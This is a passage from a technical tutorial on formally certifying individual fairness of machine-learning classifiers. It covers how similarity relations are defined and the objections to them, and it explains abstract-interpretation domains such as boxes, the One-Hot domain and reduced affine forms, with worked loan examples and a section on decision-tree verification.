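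A single threshold for all columns is convenient, but it ties the tolerance to how widely a feature happens to vary in the data. For the bank, 0.3 means 3 years and 750 euros. If the bank considers 1 year and 1,000 euros more sensible, it needs thresholds of 0.1 for age and 0.4 for the amount. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, a framework for certifying neural networks, give every feature its own threshold:

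|xᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every i.

Setting the threshold δᵢ to zero for all categorical features gives the noise relation, and setting it to zero for everything except the sensitive attributes gives the category relation. If δᵢ is nonzero for both the numerical features and the sensitive attributes, both kinds of change can occur together, as Khedr and Shoukry's combined property allows. Although δᵢ can differ between features, they gave all numerical features the same threshold in their experiments on Adult, between 0.02 and 0.1 on data scaled from 0 to 1.

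When a feature takes only whole numbers, the box can include fractional values that never occur in the data, and these can cause false alarms. Adult records ages in full years, so a tolerance of 3.95 years makes a 41-year-old similar to people aged 38 to 44, which is seven recorded ages. A tolerance of 4 years would make it nine. The box, however, covers every value from 37.05 to 44.95. If a decision tree changes its answer at 44.5, the verifier finds a different label at 44.95 and reports unfairness, although all seven recorded ages get the same label. Shrinking the box to [38, 44] removes this false alarm without excluding any possible input.

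The tolerance may have no effect on features with few values. If the number of dependants has a standard deviation of 1, a tolerance of 0.3 never makes someone with no dependants similar to someone with one. The analyst should either raise the tolerance for that feature or treat it as categorical.

Letting another feature vary makes the similar set larger. Pal and colleagues count seven numerical features in German Credit, so a noise box over all of them has 2⁷ = 128 corners, and doubling the threshold multiplies its volume by 128. Category changes multiply the number of boxes. For the bank's applicant, letting sex vary turns one rectangle of ages and amounts into two, and letting housing vary as well makes six.

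The volume exaggerates how much harder the fairness condition becomes, at least for simple models. For a linear score with weights wᵢ, noise can shift the result by at most

τ · Σ |wᵢ|, summed over the columns in N,

so each new column adds its own term. In the bank's model, age and amount have weights 1 and −1, and a threshold of 0.3 can shift the score by 0.6. A third column with a weight of 0.1 would raise that to 0.63.

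## Judging whether the relation captures who is really similar

A verifier takes the similarity relation as given. Its proof can be correct even if the relation leaves out the comparisons that matter in a discrimination complaint, so the analyst should first work out which unfair models would pass verification.

### Noise: arbitrary cut-offs and recording errors

A certificate under the noise relation shows that small numerical differences, including small recording errors, do not change a person's label. If a clerk enters our applicant's loan as 6,200 euros instead of 6,000, the error is 0.08 standard deviations. A certificate at the recorded vector with a threshold of 0.3 then proves that the error did not change the decision.

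The certificate is no evidence about sex discrimination, because the noise relation holds sex fixed. If a lender grants every man a loan and refuses every woman, each set of similar people contains only one sex and gets only one label, so the certified rate is 100%. The noise relation is relevant to discrimination only when it varies a feature that people can be discriminated against for, such as age. Even then, it detects a fixed age limit only for people close to that age.

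A model can also fail under noise without being unfair. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) cites Johnson and Jordan's argument that a rule of treating like cases alike, with likeness measured by distance, would forbid useful legal limits such as a minimum driving age. A counterexample at such a limit reflects the law, so the analyst has no reason to retrain the model to remove it.

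### Categories: direct use and proxies

A certificate under the category relation shows that the model's decision for that person does not depend directly on the sensitive attribute. A model that does not take the attribute as an input always passes, so its 100% certified rate gives no information beyond its list of input columns.

Other columns can carry the same information as a protected attribute, which makes them proxies for it. In their paper on *FairLay-ML*, a tool for debugging unfair models, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) mention postcodes as a common proxy for race, and "husband" and "wife" as proxies for sex.

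Suppose a bank has 1,000 white and 1,000 black applicants. Of the white applicants, 800 live in the north of the town and 200 in the south, and for black applicants the numbers are reversed. The bank's model reads postcode and income but not race. It approves 90% of northern and 50% of southern applicants, with no difference between the races inside either district. The approvals are then

- white: 0.9 × 800 + 0.5 × 200 = 820, or 82%
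- black: 0.9 × 200 + 0.5 × 800 = 580, or 58%.

The 24-percentage-point gap is the difference in where the groups live times the difference in approval rates, (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.5). A verifier that lets race vary would still certify all 2,000 applicants, though counting approvals by race reveals the gap.

The analyst could also let postcode vary, and the model would then fail wherever postcode changes the label. But this would also forbid uses of postcode that the bank might defend, such as assessing flood risk for a mortgage. Income may correlate with race too, and few people would want a lender to ignore it. So the analyst can't use correlation alone to decide which columns belong in the relation.

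### A woman recorded as "husband"

Changing one column while fixing the rest can produce people who could not exist. Adult has a column for household role, with "husband" and "wife" among its values, so the category relation on sex pairs a married man with a woman recorded as a husband. Yu and colleagues describe a black male cleaner, recorded as a husband, who works 80 hours a week. Their model predicted a high income for him and a low one when they changed his sex. When they also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction returned to high. A verifier using the plain category relation would count this man as a case of unfairness because the prediction changes when he is compared with a woman recorded as a husband.

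They checked 100 randomly chosen tests of this kind by hand. Changing sex alone raised a false alarm in 20.4% of the harmless cases (which matches 10 of 49) and missed 27.5% of the discriminatory ones (which matches 14 of 51), so about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. The missed cases are more serious for certification, because the proof that sex alone makes no difference would be valid, but a husband and the corresponding wife would still get different labels.

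One remedy is to link the columns, which removes the impossible people. Let s(x) be the person x with the sex switched and "husband" and "wife" exchanged, and call x and s(x) similar. Applying s twice returns the original person, so this is again an equivalence relation, with two members in each class. A model that predicts a high income for husbands and a low one for everyone else does not use the sex column, so it scores 100% under the plain relation. Under the linked relation it fails for every husband and every wife, which exposes its use of a proxy for sex.

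Fairness testers already use such links. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) applies a rule of thumb that a married woman cannot be a "husband", and *Fairness Invariants* (2026) updates dependent features when it flips a protected one. But people disagree about which links are right. In a class survey by Yu and colleagues, 9 of 17 students found a female counterpart who received a worse prediction than the original man. In 12 reviews of these counterparts, classmates always accepted them as possible people, but in half of the reviews they objected that the counterpart differed too much from the original. Some students also thought that a separated person could still be a husband or wife.

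### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, base the similarity relation on causes. They require that the distribution of predictions for a person stay the same in a world where her protected attribute, and the features it influences, had been different. Working out how those features would change requires a causal model, which gives each feature as a function of its causes.

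Their example is a law school that predicts students' first-year grades. In their causal model, as *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) presents it, sex, race and an unobserved quantity called knowledge influence grades and test scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

test score = 150 + 5k − 4r,

where k is knowledge and r is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for others. A student in that group scores 156. Solving the equation gives k = 2. Setting r to 0 while keeping k gives 160, the score she would have had in the other group. If the school admits everyone with at least 158, it refuses her but would have admitted her counterfactual self. This rule never reads race, so it passes the category relation for every student. A rule that admits by k alone would satisfy counterfactual fairness, and *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024)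 describes this way of building a fair predictor from hidden variables.

When the equations determine the hidden quantities exactly, as here, the similar set contains just the student and her counterfactual self, and checking it takes two runs of the classifier. Justifying the causal model is harder. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) points out that several causal models can be consistent with the same data. In the bank's town, two causal models could fit the same table of races and postcodes. In one, housing discrimination pushed black families to the south, so changing an applicant's race can change her postcode, and the bank's lending model may fail the fairness check. In the other, some third factor shaped both race and residence, but race did not affect where people live. Changing race then does not change the postcode, and the same lending model passes.

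Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020) note in *Abstracting Fairness* that a blatantly unfair classifier can satisfy the definition if someone pairs it with a contrived causal model. In their example, the causal model for home loans hides the bias by using postcode in place of race.

### Written rules and human judgments

A written rule can correct for disadvantage. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) imagines a college concluding that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from group A by about 100 points on the SAT, an American admissions test. The college could then count an applicant from group A with 1500 as similar to an applicant from group B with 1600.

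This rule conflicts with the category relation. A cut-off at 1550 for everybody passes the category relation but gives Binns's two applicants different labels. Requiring both relations everywhere would be worse, because every score would have to get the same label as the score 100 points higher. For example, the category relation pairs a B applicant at 1500 with an A applicant at 1500, and the correction pairs that A applicant with a B applicant at 1600, so all three must get the same label. Fleisher raises a similar objection to methods that require the same result whenever only a sensitive attribute changes, because affirmative action cannot count as fair under them.

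Others ask people to make comparisons. Christina Ilvento proposed questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", which people tend to find easier than putting a number on a distance. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that her method also needs a few numerical distances and requires perfect answers to the comparisons. Their own method uses only comparisons and allows errors. It learns a Mahalanobis distance,

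d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)),

where the matrix K sets how much each difference, and each combination of differences, counts. They assume that a judge picks k as the closer person with probability

exp(d²(i, j)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))).

If the squared distance is 1 to j and 2 to k, the judge wrongly picks k about 27% of the time. The algorithm estimates the pairwise distances from the answers, derives a first guess at K, and adjusts K step by step to make the observed answers more probable.

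In their tests, it converged to the true matrix, and networks trained for fairness under the learned distance were almost equally fair under the true one, with differences below 1% on the measure they used. But a computer generated both the true distances and the answers. The synthetic tests, with 120 people, used about 840,000 answers, far more than any panel would give. The true matrix also had rank 3 for 20 features, so differences in 17 independent directions did not affect the distance. Under such a distance, the set of people similar to a given person extends without limit in those directions, and a certificate would have to cover all of it.

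Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, had ten people judge the similarity of defendants in the COMPAS data from profiles that omitted race. They judged 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Their agreement was 0.55 for the black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shah fitted a Mahalanobis distance for each group to the majority votes. Then 30 black and 30 white respondents judged how far the risk scores of similar defendants could acceptably differ. The median tolerance was 0.039 for the black panel and 0.063 for the white panel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap does not establish that the two populations differ, because the uncertainty interval for a second estimate of it includes zero.

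Shah acknowledges that the design is limited because it only compares members of the same group. A model could therefore give every member of one group a score of 0 and every member of the other a score of 1 without breaking any constraint. Detecting discrimination between groups requires judgments about pairs with one member from each group.

Human judgment can also help decide which features belong in the relation. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism* (2025) proposes showing crowdworkers pairs of defendants who are similar under a candidate relation but received very different risk scores. If the crowdworkers often consider the difference fair, the relation probably omits a feature they find relevant or includes one they don't. The experiment compares relations with and without a disputed feature such as race.

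Distances can also be derived from the data without any such judgments, for instance by clustering people and treating members of a cluster as alike. But a table of loans doesn't show which differences ought to matter, and Olson and colleagues consider deriving distances this way an ill-posed problem without further context.

### The metric a model already satisfies

Yeom and Fredrikson reverse the procedure by starting from a trained model, finding a distance under which it is fair, and letting people judge whether that distance is reasonable. Since a model that is fair under one distance is also fair under any larger one, they look for a minimal metric. A distance D from some family is minimal for a model h if h satisfies the Lipschitz condition under D but not under any other distance in the family that is less than or equal to D everywhere.

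If the family contains all distances, the answer is useless. The unique minimal metric is then the difference between the model's own outputs, which merely restates the model. They therefore restrict the family to weighted distances of the form

D(x, y) = (Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0.

For a linear model h(x) = b + Σ βᵢxᵢ, the unique minimal metric in this family has p = 1 and weights equal to the absolute coefficients:

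D*(x, y) = Σ |βᵢ| |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

The proof has two steps. First, h is fair under D*, because

|h(x) − h(y)| = |Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)| ≤ Σ |βᵢ| |xᵢ − yᵢ| = D*(x, y).

Second, any distance D in the family under which h is fair is at least as large as D* everywhere. Take any x and y, and build a point y′ that differs from x by the same amount as y in every coordinate, with each direction chosen so that βᵢ(xᵢ − y′ᵢ) is never negative. No terms cancel, so h(x) − h(y′) = D*(x, y), and fairness under D gives D(x, y′) ≥ D*(x, y). Since D depends only on the absolute differences, D(x, y) = D(x, y′) ≥ D*(x, y). Any such D other than D* must therefore be larger than D* somewhere, which makes D* the only minimal one.

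For the bank's score, age − amount + 1, the weights are 1 for age, 1 for amount and 0 for everything else. In real units, a difference of 10 years counts as much as a difference of 2,500 euros, and a loan officer can judge whether that is reasonable without knowing any mathematics. The metric also gives a certificate directly, since our applicant's score is 0.8 and so everyone at a distance below 0.8 from her gets the loan too.

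A weight of zero for race would show that the model does not use race directly, and any weight on postcode would be visible. With one-hot columns, however, D* can overstate the difference between two people. If a model has a coefficient of 0.1 on both "female" and "male", switching sex leaves its score unchanged, but D* adds the two weights and gives a distance of 0.2. This happens because the theorem covers all real vectors, including those with both columns set to 1. Encoding a two-valued attribute in a single column avoids the problem.

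Neural networks rarely have a minimal metric that is easy to compute. For them, Yeom and Fredrikson choose the metric first and change the model to fit it, using randomised smoothing. The smoothed model adds random noise t to the input many times and returns the share of each label:

h(x)[y] = Pr[f(x + t) = y].

For two labels and a weighted distance with p = 2, adding normally distributed noise with variance 1/(2πwᵢ) to each coordinate guarantees fairness for every original model f. In one dimension, suppose f switches from 0 to 1 at some threshold. The smoothed probability follows a cumulative normal curve whose steepest slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Substituting the variance gives √w, which is the rate at which the distance grows. A smaller weight requires wider noise, and a weight of zero would require infinite variance, so this method can't enforce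 a distance of zero between people of different races.

Smoothing can lower accuracy only slightly. On brain recordings labelled for seizures, the original network was 96.6% accurate, compared with 82.2% for a logistic regression. Smoothing lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points for the distances with p = 1 and p = 2. However, with 100,000 noise samples, the condition holds only approximately and with high probability. It also covers only the returned probabilities, so it isn't guaranteed to hold after a cutoff is applied to them.

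### Objections to the principle

Philosophers have long objected that "treat like cases alike" is empty until somebody specifies what makes cases alike. Fleisher applies this objection to individual fairness with two university admissions systems. One ranks white applicants higher because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed by the university's measures. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to offset bias and unequal preparation. Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under a suitable distance of its own, so the condition can distinguish them only if a prior moral judgment is built into the distance. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, similarly observe that defining the metric seems to require first solving a non-trivial fairness problem.

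Fleisher grants that once people have made the moral judgments, they can still use a similarity metric to collect them in one place and the fairness condition to identify decisions that depart from them. This defence suits certification well, because a verifier can apply an agreed standard to infinitely many possible people, but it does not help people agree on the standard.

Averaging over a panel of judges cancels independent errors but not a prejudice that most of them share. Olson and colleagues model errors as random around a true distance, so if judges systematically exaggerate the differences between black and white applicants, collecting more answers would only give a more precise estimate of the exaggerated distance. Fleisher recommends also using group measures, since a bias that nobody notices in single comparisons may show up in the totals.

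A system can treat similar people similarly and still treat them all badly. In another of Fleisher's cases, the makers of a risk tool raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. Similar defendants still get similar scores, but each has grounds for complaint. Fleisher is unconvinced by the reply that this is some wrong other than unfairness, partly because influential theories of justice tie justice to fairness. A certificate offers no protection against this treatment, whether or not it counts as unfair.

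Binns describes a legal ideal that sounds close to individual fairness but conflicts with it. Under *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, the German term for justice in the particular case, officials should assess a person on her own circumstances and not by generalising from others. Every trained classifier gives the same answer to people with the same features, and a certificate proves that it gives the same answer to a set of people with different features. Only a human reviewer who can consider facts outside the feature vector could come closer to the ideal. Binns also argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. If a college attributes a gap between groups to discrimination, it can correct for it in a group measure or in the similarity relation, as with the 100 SAT points.

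Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, note that a plaintiff can demonstrate a violation with just two people. But under the usual definition this shows only that the two were treated differently, and she has to show that she was harmed. Ben-David and colleagues propose adding an order on the outcomes, so that in a loan case the refused applicant is the one harmed. For Adult, the model predicts income, and those outcomes have no obvious order. Even in lending, the refused applicant may simply have the weaker application, like the 37-year-old who asks for 7,000 euros.

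Fleisher's remaining objection is to using numbers at all. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, and the committee is still reasonably undecided. Let A be an ideal applicant, and treat indecision as equal distance from A. Then d(A, Bridget) equals both d(A, Claire) and d(A, Claire + 20), although the extra points bring Claire closer to A. No real numbers satisfy all these conditions. The argument is weaker against the yes-or-no relations that verifiers use. The committee can declare Bridget similar to both versions of Claire without assigning any distances, but such a relation cannot also record that Claire's application improved.

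## Representing the similar inputs in an abstract domain

The analysis of a classifier starts from one abstract value a, which has to cover everyone similar to the person x:

P_S(x) ⊆ γ(a).

Ranzato and colleagues derive fairness at x from this condition and a second one, that the analysis of the abstract value a returns only the label C(x). If the abstract value left out a similar person, the verifier could issue a certificate even though that person gets a different label. Extra vectors don't invalidate a certificate, but they make it harder to obtain, because a single extra vector with another label prevents certification.

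### Noise relations

A box represents a noise relation exactly, with no extra vectors, because each numerical column varies independently between two bounds. For the bank's applicant, this is the box of ages and amounts used earlier, with the five one-hot columns fixed, so "rent" gets the interval [1, 1] and "own" gets [0, 0].

The box may still include values that a feature cannot take. For example, the box around an applicant who asks for 500 euros runs from −250 to 1,250 euros, so the analyst should cut it off at zero. PyFair, a fairness testing tool for neural networks presented in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), likewise restricts each continuous feature to its admissible range.

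Rounding can make a box too small, which is worse than making it too large. In double precision, adding the threshold of 0.3 to the applicant's standardised age of 0.6 gives 0.8999999999999999, so the box leaves out a similar applicant whose age is stored as 0.9. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) describes the standard remedy of rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up to the next number the machine can store.

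### Why a category relation is not a box

If sex may change, its two one-hot columns hold either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The smallest box that contains both vectors is [0, 1] × [0, 1], which also contains invalid encodings: (0, 0), (1, 1) and infinitely many fractional vectors. Any convex shape that contains both valid vectors also contains invalid ones, such as the midpoint (0.5, 0.5).

Ranzato and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a forest of two trees and a feature "colour", encoded in the columns white and black. The first tree votes "grant" if white is above 0.5 and "refuse" otherwise. The second votes "refuse" if black is above 0.5 and "grant" otherwise. A white person, (1, 0), gets two votes for "grant". At (0, 0) the vote is tied, so the analysis of the box reports that the forest is unfair to white people, although this counterexample has no colour and corresponds to no person.

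The example is flawed because a black person, (0, 1), gets two votes for "refuse", so the forest is unfair and the verifier reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. Swapping the two labels in the second tree and adding a third tree that always votes "grant" produces an actual false alarm.

| (white, black) | Published forest | Changed forest |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | grant, grant: grant | grant, refuse, grant: grant |
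| (0, 1) | refuse, refuse: refuse | refuse, grant, grant: grant |
| (0, 0) | refuse, grant: tie | refuse, refuse, grant: refuse |

The changed forest approves the loan for both real people, so it is fair. An analysis of the box still classifies the forest as unfair because the box includes (0, 0), where the forest refuses the loan.

### Adding the one-hot constraints

The remedy of Ranzato and colleagues is a reduced product, which combines two abstract domains and uses the information in each to tighten the other. They keep the box for the numerical features and add two constraints on the k columns of each categorical feature:

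- each column is 0 or 1;
- the columns sum to 1.

Only the k valid categories satisfy both. For colour, this leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the verifier can certify the changed forest. If only sex may change, the housing category of the bank's applicant stays the same, because the box still sets her housing columns to 1, 0 and 0.

Verifiers that pass the whole problem to a solver use the same constraints. Ruoss and colleagues give each category a binary variable, require each feature's variables to sum to 1, and place two bounds on each number. This encoding of the similar set is also exact.

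The constraints suit decision trees because a tree only compares its input columns with thresholds and never changes them. Support vector machines and neural networks compute new values from the columns. Once a model has multiplied a column by 3, or shifted and squared it, its values may no longer be 0 and 1, and the columns of a feature may no longer sum to 1.

### The One-Hot domain

Pal and colleagues designed an abstract domain that survives such operations. For each category i it stores a pair

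(aᵢ,f , aᵢ,t),

where aᵢ,f is the column's current value if the category was originally off, and aᵢ,t its current value if the category was on. Each entry is a constant, or ⊥ if that case is impossible, or ⊤ if the value could be any number.

To recover the vectors that an abstract value stands for, suppose that category i was the one that was on. Column i then takes its "on" value and all other columns take their "off" values:

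γᵢ(a) = { x : xᵢ ∈ γ(aᵢ,t), and xⱼ ∈ γ(aⱼ,f) for every j ≠ i }.

The concretization γ(a) is the union of these sets over all k categories. A case is empty if any entry it uses is ⊥.

Take a colour that can be red, green or blue, and suppose that only red and green are possible. The abstract value is

a = ((0, 1), (0, 1), (0, ⊥)).

The case "red" gives the vector (1, 0, 0), the case "green" gives (0, 1, 0), and the case "blue" is empty. The smallest box containing both vectors is [0, 1] × [0, 1] × [0, 0], which also contains (0.4, 0.8, 0).

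Pal and colleagues prove that every set X of one-hot vectors has an exact representation of this kind. In this representation, aᵢ,f is 0 if some vector in X has a 0 in column i, and ⊥ otherwise. Similarly, aᵢ,t is 1 if some vector in X has a 1 in column i, and ⊥ otherwise. If X contains the vector for category i, then aᵢ,t is 1 and every other column has an "off" value of 0, so case i yields exactly that vector. If X does not contain it, aᵢ,t is ⊥ and case i is empty.

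Implementations of the domain should follow the paper's definition, not its remark that case i is empty if either aᵢ,f or aᵢ,t is ⊥. The value for "red only" is ((⊥, 1), (0, ⊥), (0, ⊥)), and its case "red" uses the entries 1, 0 and 0, so that case isn't empty. Under the remark, this value would represent nobody, and a verifier could certify anything about it.

To apply a function f to every column, the analysis applies it to each stored constant and leaves ⊥ and ⊤ as they are. Pal and colleagues use f(x) = x² − 3x + 1, for which f(0) = 1 and f(1) = −1. The red-green value becomes

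((1, −1), (1, −1), (1, ⊥)),

which stands for (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). These are exactly the results of applying f to the two original vectors.

The box does much worse on the same function. For a column in [0, 1], the square lies in [0, 1] and −3x in [−3, 0], so the sum with 1 is

[0, 1] + [−3, 0] + [1, 1] = [−2, 2].

To reach −2, the column would have to be 0 in the square and 1 in the linear term. The box now allows every value from −2 to 2 for red and green, although only −1 and 1 can occur.

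By a second theorem, applying f in this way is always sound. It is also complete if no entry is ⊤, even after any number of functions in a row. The condition is needed because ⊤ discards information. For example, the square of an unknown number can't be negative, but the domain maps ⊤ to ⊤, which allows negative values. An analysis that starts from an exact one-hot set contains no ⊤, and applying functions to its constants doesn't introduce any.

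The representation is also small. For N categorical features with at most V values each, it needs on the order of NV pairs, while the number of combinations can reach V to the power N. With ten features of five values each, 50 pairs represent 9,765,625 combinations.

### Turning the cases into a score

A classifier eventually adds up the contributions of all columns, and the analysis can lose precision at this point. In an example by Pal and colleagues, the numerical features contribute between −2 and 4 to the score of a support vector machine. The categorical feature's abstract value is

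((2, −1), (3, ⊥), (3, 2)),

which stands for the vectors (−1, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 2). They convert each column into an interval and add everything up:

[−2, 4] + [−1, 2] + [3, 3] + [2, 3] = [2, 12].

But the columns of the first vector sum to 5 and those of the second to 7, so the true range of the categorical part is [5, 7] and the total is [3, 11]. Both total ranges are entirely positive, so the loss of precision doesn't change the result here. If the classifier subtracted another 2.5 from the score, only the second calculation would give a certificate.

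In a linear support vector machine, a plain box gives exact bounds on how much a categorical feature with two categories contributes to the score. The weight of column j is the sum of αᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ over the training points i, and the standard training problem requires the sum of αᵢyᵢ to be zero. Every training point has exactly one 1 among the columns of a categorical feature, so the weights of these columns sum to zero. With two categories, the weights are w and −w. A real person contributes one of these two values, and the box gives the interval from −|w| to |w|. With three categories, the bounds can be loose. If the weights are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, a real person contributes at most 0.2, but the box also includes points that belong to both of the first two categories, so its upper bound is 0.3.

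The published results fit this. *Abstract Interpretation-Based Feature Importance for SVMs* (Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, reports that the One-Hot domain made no difference to the linear models on Adult and German Credit, where only sex may change. On Communities and Crime, where the state may change, it raised the certified rate under the category relation from 0.75% to 60.9% (from 3 to 243 of the 399 test communities).

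The software could not have produced the 240 additional certificates by using one interval per column, because for a linear score that gives the same total as the box. The 2022 version describes a different step, which takes the smallest and largest contribution over the valid vectors of each feature. That step is the better one to use when reimplementing the method.

### Reduced affine forms

Numerical features need a remedy for the dependency problem of boxes. An affine form writes an interval [l, u] as its midpoint plus a multiple of a noise symbol ε, which ranges over [−1, 1]:

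(l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2) · ε.

The applicant's age becomes 0.6 + 0.3ε₁ and her amount becomes 0.8 + 0.3ε₂. The contrived score (age + 0.5) − age, which could not be decided with a box, is now (1.1 + 0.3ε₁) − (0.6 + 0.3ε₁) = 0.5. Both terms contain ε₁ because they come from the same age, so the 0.3ε₁ parts cancel.

Additions and multiplications by a constant are exact. A product of two forms generally isn't an affine form, so the analysis has to approximate it. Consider the square of x = a₀ + Σ aᵢεᵢ:

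x² = a₀² + 2a₀ Σ aᵢεᵢ + (Σ aᵢεᵢ)².

The last term lies between 0 and r², where r = Σ |aᵢ|. The analysis replaces it with r²/2 + (r²/2) · ε_new, where ε_new is a fresh symbol. For a column x = 0.5 + 0.5ε, this gives x² = 0.375 + 0.5ε + 0.125ε_new. The function x² − 3x + 1 then becomes −0.125 − ε + 0.125ε_new, which lies in [−1.25, 1]. This interval is much tighter than the box's [−2, 2], but the analysis still can't represent the fact that only −1 and 1 occur.

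A fresh symbol for every nonlinear operation soon becomes expensive. A support vector machine compares each input with many stored training points, and with a quadratic kernel each comparison adds a symbol. Ranzato and Zanella therefore use reduced affine forms, which have a fixed length:

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ + a_r ε_r, with a_r ≥ 0.

The form has one symbol for each of the n input features and one more, ε_r, that collects all the approximation errors. These errors add up and never cancel, because the form no longer records which operation each one came from.

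In Ranzato and Zanella's opening example, a support vector machine with four stored points and a quadratic kernel classifies inputs with x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [0, 2]. Boxes bound the score between −9.2 and 12.7, which leaves the class undecided because the score could have either sign. The reported range for the reduced affine form is 0.20 to 3.07, which is entirely positive and therefore certifies the input.

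Their printed calculation contains an error, but its conclusion still holds. They expand (46 + 10ε₁ − 4ε₂)² as 2232 + 920ε₁ − 368ε₂ + 80ε_r. When ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0, the square is 2116, but the expansion only allows values from 2152 to 2312. They seem to have bounded the nonlinear part by its values at the corners of the box and missed that it is 0 at the center. With the correct bounds, the lowest possible score drops from 0.20 to about 0.13, which is still positive.

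### Relations made of several parts

Some similar sets are unions that no single abstract value describes well. The verifier can analyse each part of such a union separately, but every analysis must return only C(x). If each part only needed a single label, one part could get "grant" throughout and another "refuse".

Analyzing noise and category changes separately can certify many more inputs under the union of the two. For a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel on German Credit, Pal and colleagues certified 78.5% of the borrowers under noise and 76.0% under category changes, but only 10.0% when both could occur together. The two separate analyses certify at least 78.5 + 76.0 − 100 = 54.5% under the union.

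Links between columns, such as sex and household role, are also a reason to split the analysis. An abstract value that lets the two vary independently includes a female "husband" and a male "wife". Running one analysis for each valid combination excludes these cases.

A conditional relation needs only one box per person, even though it resembles a union of two noise relations, because each person falls on one side of the cut and the box can stop there. In the Adult dataset, the box for a 38-year-old must exclude the cut point of 37. Ranzato and colleagues allow boxes with open ends, which can exclude it. A tool that only has closed boxes would include 37, and a tree that splits exactly there would then fail for the 38-year-old. Because Adult records age in whole years, the analyst can start the box at 38 instead.

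Ruoss and colleagues encode such alternatives in a single solver query and let the solver search through them. They give each part of the relation a binary variable that equals 1 exactly when a candidate satisfies that part, and require the variables to sum to at least 1.

### Choosing a representation

For a small category relation, the analyst may not need an abstract domain. If only sex may change and the data record two values, the similar set has two members, and running the classifier on both decides the case exactly. Pal and colleagues' results for a support vector machine with a radial kernel on Adult show how much precision a coarse representation can lose even on this easy problem. For the same classifier and relation, boxes certify 2.8% of people, reduced affine forms 42.4%, and reduced affine forms with the One-Hot domain 97.9%.

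Enumeration alone does not work when the relation allows noise. When sex and the numerical features may change together, adding the One-Hot domain to reduced affine forms raises the certified rate for this classifier from 37.2% to 95.4%. The analyst could instead run separate noise analyses for women and men, which removes all the impossible category vectors without a special domain. This is practical for two or six combinations of categories, but not for the 9,765,625 that ten features with five values each produce.

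## Certifying decision trees and forests

A decision tree compares one column at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presented Silva, a verifier for trees, which Ranzato and colleagues later used to check fairness. Silva is fast and exact on a single tree. It is also exact on a forest if it finishes, but some forests take too long.

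### A worked example

Suppose the bank uses a tree with three leaves, whose thresholds correspond to 7,000 euros and 35 years.

| Leaf | Conditions on the path from the root | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | amount ≤ 1.2, age ≤ 0 | refuse |
| B | amount ≤ 1.2, age > 0 | grant |
| C | amount > 1.2 | refuse |

For each leaf, Silva collects these conditions and intersects them with the person's box. If the intersection isn't empty, the leaf is reachable. Silva certifies the person if every reachable leaf has her label.

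With a threshold of 0.3, our applicant's box covers ages from 0.3 to 0.9 and amounts from 0.5 to 1.1. Leaf A requires an age of at most 0 and leaf C requires an amount above 1.2, so the box reaches only leaf B. This certifies that everyone similar to her gets the loan.

A 37-year-old who also wants 6,000 euros has a box with scaled ages from −0.1 to 0.5. The box crosses the split at 0 and reaches both leaves A and B, so the tree is unfair at this input. The part of the box inside leaf A is a set of counterexamples, people aged 34 to 35 who want between 5,250 and 6,750 euros. Silva outputs a box of counterexamples like this one, which gives the analyst more information than a single vector would.

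The tree can still be fair when a box straddles a split. For example, the box for a 30-year-old who wants to borrow 6,500 euros reaches leaves A and C, which both refuse the loan, so Silva certifies this case.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) explain in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* that, for a tree with n nodes and d features, the check takes time at most proportional to nd. They compute how far a person would have to move to reach each leaf, which also gives the largest threshold at which the tree is fair. Our applicant would have to lower her age by 0.6 to reach A, or raise her amount by slightly more than 0.4 to reach C. The tree is therefore fair for her at every threshold up to 0.4, which corresponds to 4 years and 1,000 euros.

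### Why boxes lose nothing on a tree

Every condition on the path to a leaf has the form xᵢ ≤ k or xᵢ > k. Together, the conditions on feature i define an interval Jᵢ, which is the entire real line if the path never tests that feature. A vector x reaches the leaf exactly when xᵢ is in Jᵢ for every i.

A vector lies in a box h with intervals Iᵢ and reaches the leaf exactly when each xᵢ is in Iᵢ ∩ Jᵢ. Such a vector exists if and only if none of these intersections is empty, because any value can be chosen from each. So Silva marks a leaf as reachable if and only if some vector in the box reaches it, and it collects exactly the labels that the tree assigns within the box. Under a noise relation the similar set is a box, so Silva certifies a person exactly when the tree is fair at her.

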